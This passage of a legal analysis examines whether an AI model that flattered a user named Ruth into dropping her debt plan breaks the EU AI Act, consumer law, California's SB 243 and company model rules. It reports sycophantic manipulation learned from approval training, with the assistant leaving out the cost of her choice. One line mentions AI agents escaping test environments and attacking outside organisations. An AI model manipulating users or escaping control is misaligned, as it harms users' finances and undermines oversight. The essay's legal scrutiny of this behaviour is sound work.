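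The European Commission rejects that limit. It counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to undermine people's free choices or "objectively" aims to do so, and it accepts that an AI system may deploy such a technique without any human intending it. In the Commission's two examples, a system may learn to manipulate because its training data contains many instances of manipulation, or because manipulative replies can exploit training on human feedback. The second example closely matches Ruth's assistant.

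The rule makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The company could rely on the exception if the assistant gave Ruth bad advice once, by chance. It would have more difficulty if approval training had made such replies common and the company had never tested for them. The Commission gives a similar example of a well-being chatbot that pushes users into dangerous exercise. Even if its provider wanted users to be healthy, the chatbot would break the rule if the provider had taken no suitable precautions.

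This reading is close to the functional accounts of manipulation that some philosophers defend. It protects people from systems that nobody fully understands, but a court might think that it gives the word "purposefully" too little meaning, especially if it also reads the prohibition narrowly.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 without changing either provision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows two new prohibitions, one on nonconsensual sexual images of identifiable people and one on child sexual abuse material. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A company breaks them by supplying a system intended to make such material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".

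Legislators therefore know how to write a rule that doesn't depend on intention. A company could argue that legislators would have put the same test in Article 5(1)(a) if they had wanted it. A regulator could reply that they didn't need to, because the text already included "or the effect".

### Two scholarly readings

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed definitions while the Act was still a draft, building on Carroll and colleagues' axes of incentive, intent and covertness. Under its definition, a technique is purposefully manipulative if the system gains a reward by aiming for an outcome through a particular action, and the person has little awareness of how the system is trying to change them.

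Ruth's assistant had an incentive to comfort her, because comforting replies earned higher ratings, and Ruth didn't know about that incentive. But a regulator using this definition would also need evidence that the assistant aimed at an outcome. Under Ashton's conditions, as Franklin and colleagues present them, that depends on what the system predicted. This requirement is more demanding than the Commission's approach. The Commission cites the same paper by Carroll and colleagues, but only to support the point that systems can learn manipulation from their training data.

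Franklin and colleagues also wanted the Act to protect preferences, not only behaviour. A system could change what someone wants long before this affects what they do, which would make the connection hard to see. If the assistant had spent months persuading Ruth that debt doesn't matter, she might not have missed a payment until the following year. The final text still refers only to behaviour, though the Commission also counts distortions in how people form opinions and beliefs. Legislators also removed known or predicted personality traits from the draft of Article 5(1)(b), so anyone challenging an assistant that exploited Ruth's tendency to worry would have to use Article 5(1)(a).

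In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) discusses chatbots that mirror users' emotions and win their trust. He suggests that courts could attribute an intention to a chatbot based on its designers, purpose, user, or foreseeable effects. For example, the app store description of Replika, a companion chatbot, promises an emotional connection, so he treats friendship as a result its designers directly intended. Keeping users on the platform for long periods might be an indirect intention, which Ashton calls oblique.

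In Ruth's case, the designers directly intended replies that users would like. They indirectly intended flattery if they knew it would probably follow. Even if they didn't know, it might still have been foreseeable that people would give up difficult plans. The argument for foreseeability is stronger against any developer who has trained on user approval since OpenAI published its account of the 2025 update it withdrew. Krook similarly thinks that earlier chatbot cases have made some harms foreseeable.

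Krook's treatment of the Act is weak because he relies on a 2023 draft of its preamble and leaves out "or the effect" when he summarises Article 5(1)(a). He concludes that a regulator must prove intention, but that the Act treats foreseeable outcomes as intended, which he calls circular. The omitted words mean that a regulator doesn't need to impute an intention to distort behaviour. Foreseeability still matters, because the Commission asks whether the company could have foreseen the significant harm and what it did to prevent it.

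Krook's doubts about proof are more persuasive. He discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. The man was already in despair, so it would be hard to attribute his death to the chatbot alone. Krook also argues that telling users they are talking to an AI doesn't prevent emotional manipulation, much as sponsorship labels did little to protect people choosing books.

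### How much harm is significant?

Ruth loses about £490 in extra interest over the year and remains £3,000 in debt. The Act sets no minimum sum. The European Commission tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. If the assistant gave the same advice to 100,000 people like Ruth, they would lose about £49 million in total. But the Commission says the effect on each individual must be significant, so a regulator couldn't simply add up small losses.

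Ruth's case would be stronger if she had lost a tenancy or borrowed more because of the unpaid debt. Article 5(1)(b) might help someone in a worse financial position, because the Commission accepts that even temporary over-indebtedness can count as a specific economic situation. Ruth, who could afford £500 a month and save £200, probably isn't over-indebted. Loneliness and grief don't count under this provision because anyone can experience them, but exploiting them could still break Article 5(1)(a).

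The harm condition also means the prohibition allows some manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. An assistant that exaggerated the dangers of debt to keep Ruth on her original plan would probably also fall outside the prohibition, even if it distorted her reasoning.

### Has anyone enforced the prohibition?

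In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action over the Act's prohibited practices. It says the prohibitions became enforceable in August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the enforcement rules. Most member states told the Commission that they saw no need to change the list of prohibitions, but they had little experience to judge it by.

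The first formal cases under the Act are likely to concern AI agents that escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations, rather than manipulation. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing these cases, which would fall under the rules for general-purpose models. The courts have therefore not yet had a chance to decide what "purposefully" means.

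Those rules also address manipulation. Developers of the most capable models can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, to help show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, signatories must assess harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks, alongside biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The risk is that a model could enable someone to strategically distort beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must examine what their models could do, regardless of what they intend the models to do. But the chapter is about manipulation on a far larger scale than one user abandoning a debt plan.

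### Consumer law and companion chatbots

EU consumer law has a lower threshold than the AI Act because it doesn't require significant harm. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a regulator needs to show only that a misleading or aggressive practice is likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission cites a court ruling that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision, and another that an average consumer may have cognitive biases. Britain has kept much the same test in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

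Consumer law can be hard to apply to an assistant's advice because it covers commercial practices. If a card company's own assistant had advised Ruth to pay only the interest, the advice would be closely connected to a product she was paying for, and the company would earn more from her. A general-purpose assistant doesn't sell her credit, so its developer could argue that its advice wasn't a commercial practice. The laptop retailer would find that argument much harder to make.

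Consumer authorities have already acted on other faults in chatbots. In April 2026, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, accepted binding commitments from DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI about warning users of false answers (Creative Collaboration, *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*, 2026). The EU also added ChatGPT to its list of digital services that face tougher safety rules (BNN Bloomberg, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, August 2026).

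California regulates companion chatbots directly through SB 243, which requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue without proving that the operator meant harm. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) points out that people therefore don't have to wait for a regulator to act. But the law covers disclosure and safety rather than the quality of financial advice, and Ruth's assistant might not count as a companion chatbot.

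### What the companies' own rules cover

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability. A model reaches the framework's threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm on a large scale. The threshold depends on the model's potential effect. Like the Code of Practice, it could cover a model that changed millions of people's financial plans, but not one that was merely bad for Ruth.

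OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, gives more weight to aims. It forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. Ruth's assistant left out a relevant fact, but it is unclear whether a habit learned through training on approval amounts to an agenda. The Spec's separate rule against sycophancy fits her case better because it applies whether or not the assistant has an agenda.

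Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models focuses on methods. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency, and should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic also treats it as a sign that something has gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Sympathy for Ruth's stress was relevant, but offering it instead of telling her the cost of her decision probably breaks the rule. The disclosure test is less useful here, since an assistant that sincerely believed its advice was kind would be comfortable disclosing its influence.

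These documents set out how a company should build and train its models, but publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. They also don't give Ruth an obvious right to compensation. A regulator could still use them as evidence, because a company that has written a rule against sycophancy would struggle to claim it didn't foresee the problem.

### What Ruth or a regulator would have to prove

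| Rule | Main test | Need to prove that a person meant it? | Main obstacle in Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Method, effect and harm | No, on the Commission's reading | Showing that her loss is significant |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploited vulnerability, effect and harm | No | She probably isn't over-indebted |
| EU consumer law | Likely effect on a consumer's decision | No | The advice may not be a commercial practice |
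| California's SB 243 | Disclosure and safety duties | No | The assistant may not be a companion |
| Code of Practice and Google DeepMind | Capability and large-scale harm | No | One person's loss is too small |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Agenda, or sycophancy | No, but the first rule requires an agenda | Ruth can't readily enforce it |
| Anthropic's constitution | Method | No | Ruth can't readily enforce it |

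A regulator bringing a case under Article 5(1)(a) could start with an experiment comparing how the assistant and a version without the approval training affect people's debt plans. It could then check transcripts to see whether the assistant had left out costs or played on people's stress, and training records to see whether ratings had made such replies more common. The regulator would also have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely and foreseeable, and that the company's precautions were inadequate.

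Ruth would have a harder task getting her £490 back. She can report the company to an authority, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes an online complaint tool for systems that its AI Office supervises. But the Act doesn't itself give her a claim for damages, and the EU has withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability. She would have to rely on national law, such as negligence, and would probably need to prove that the assistant changed her own decision, which the regulator's trial couldn't show.
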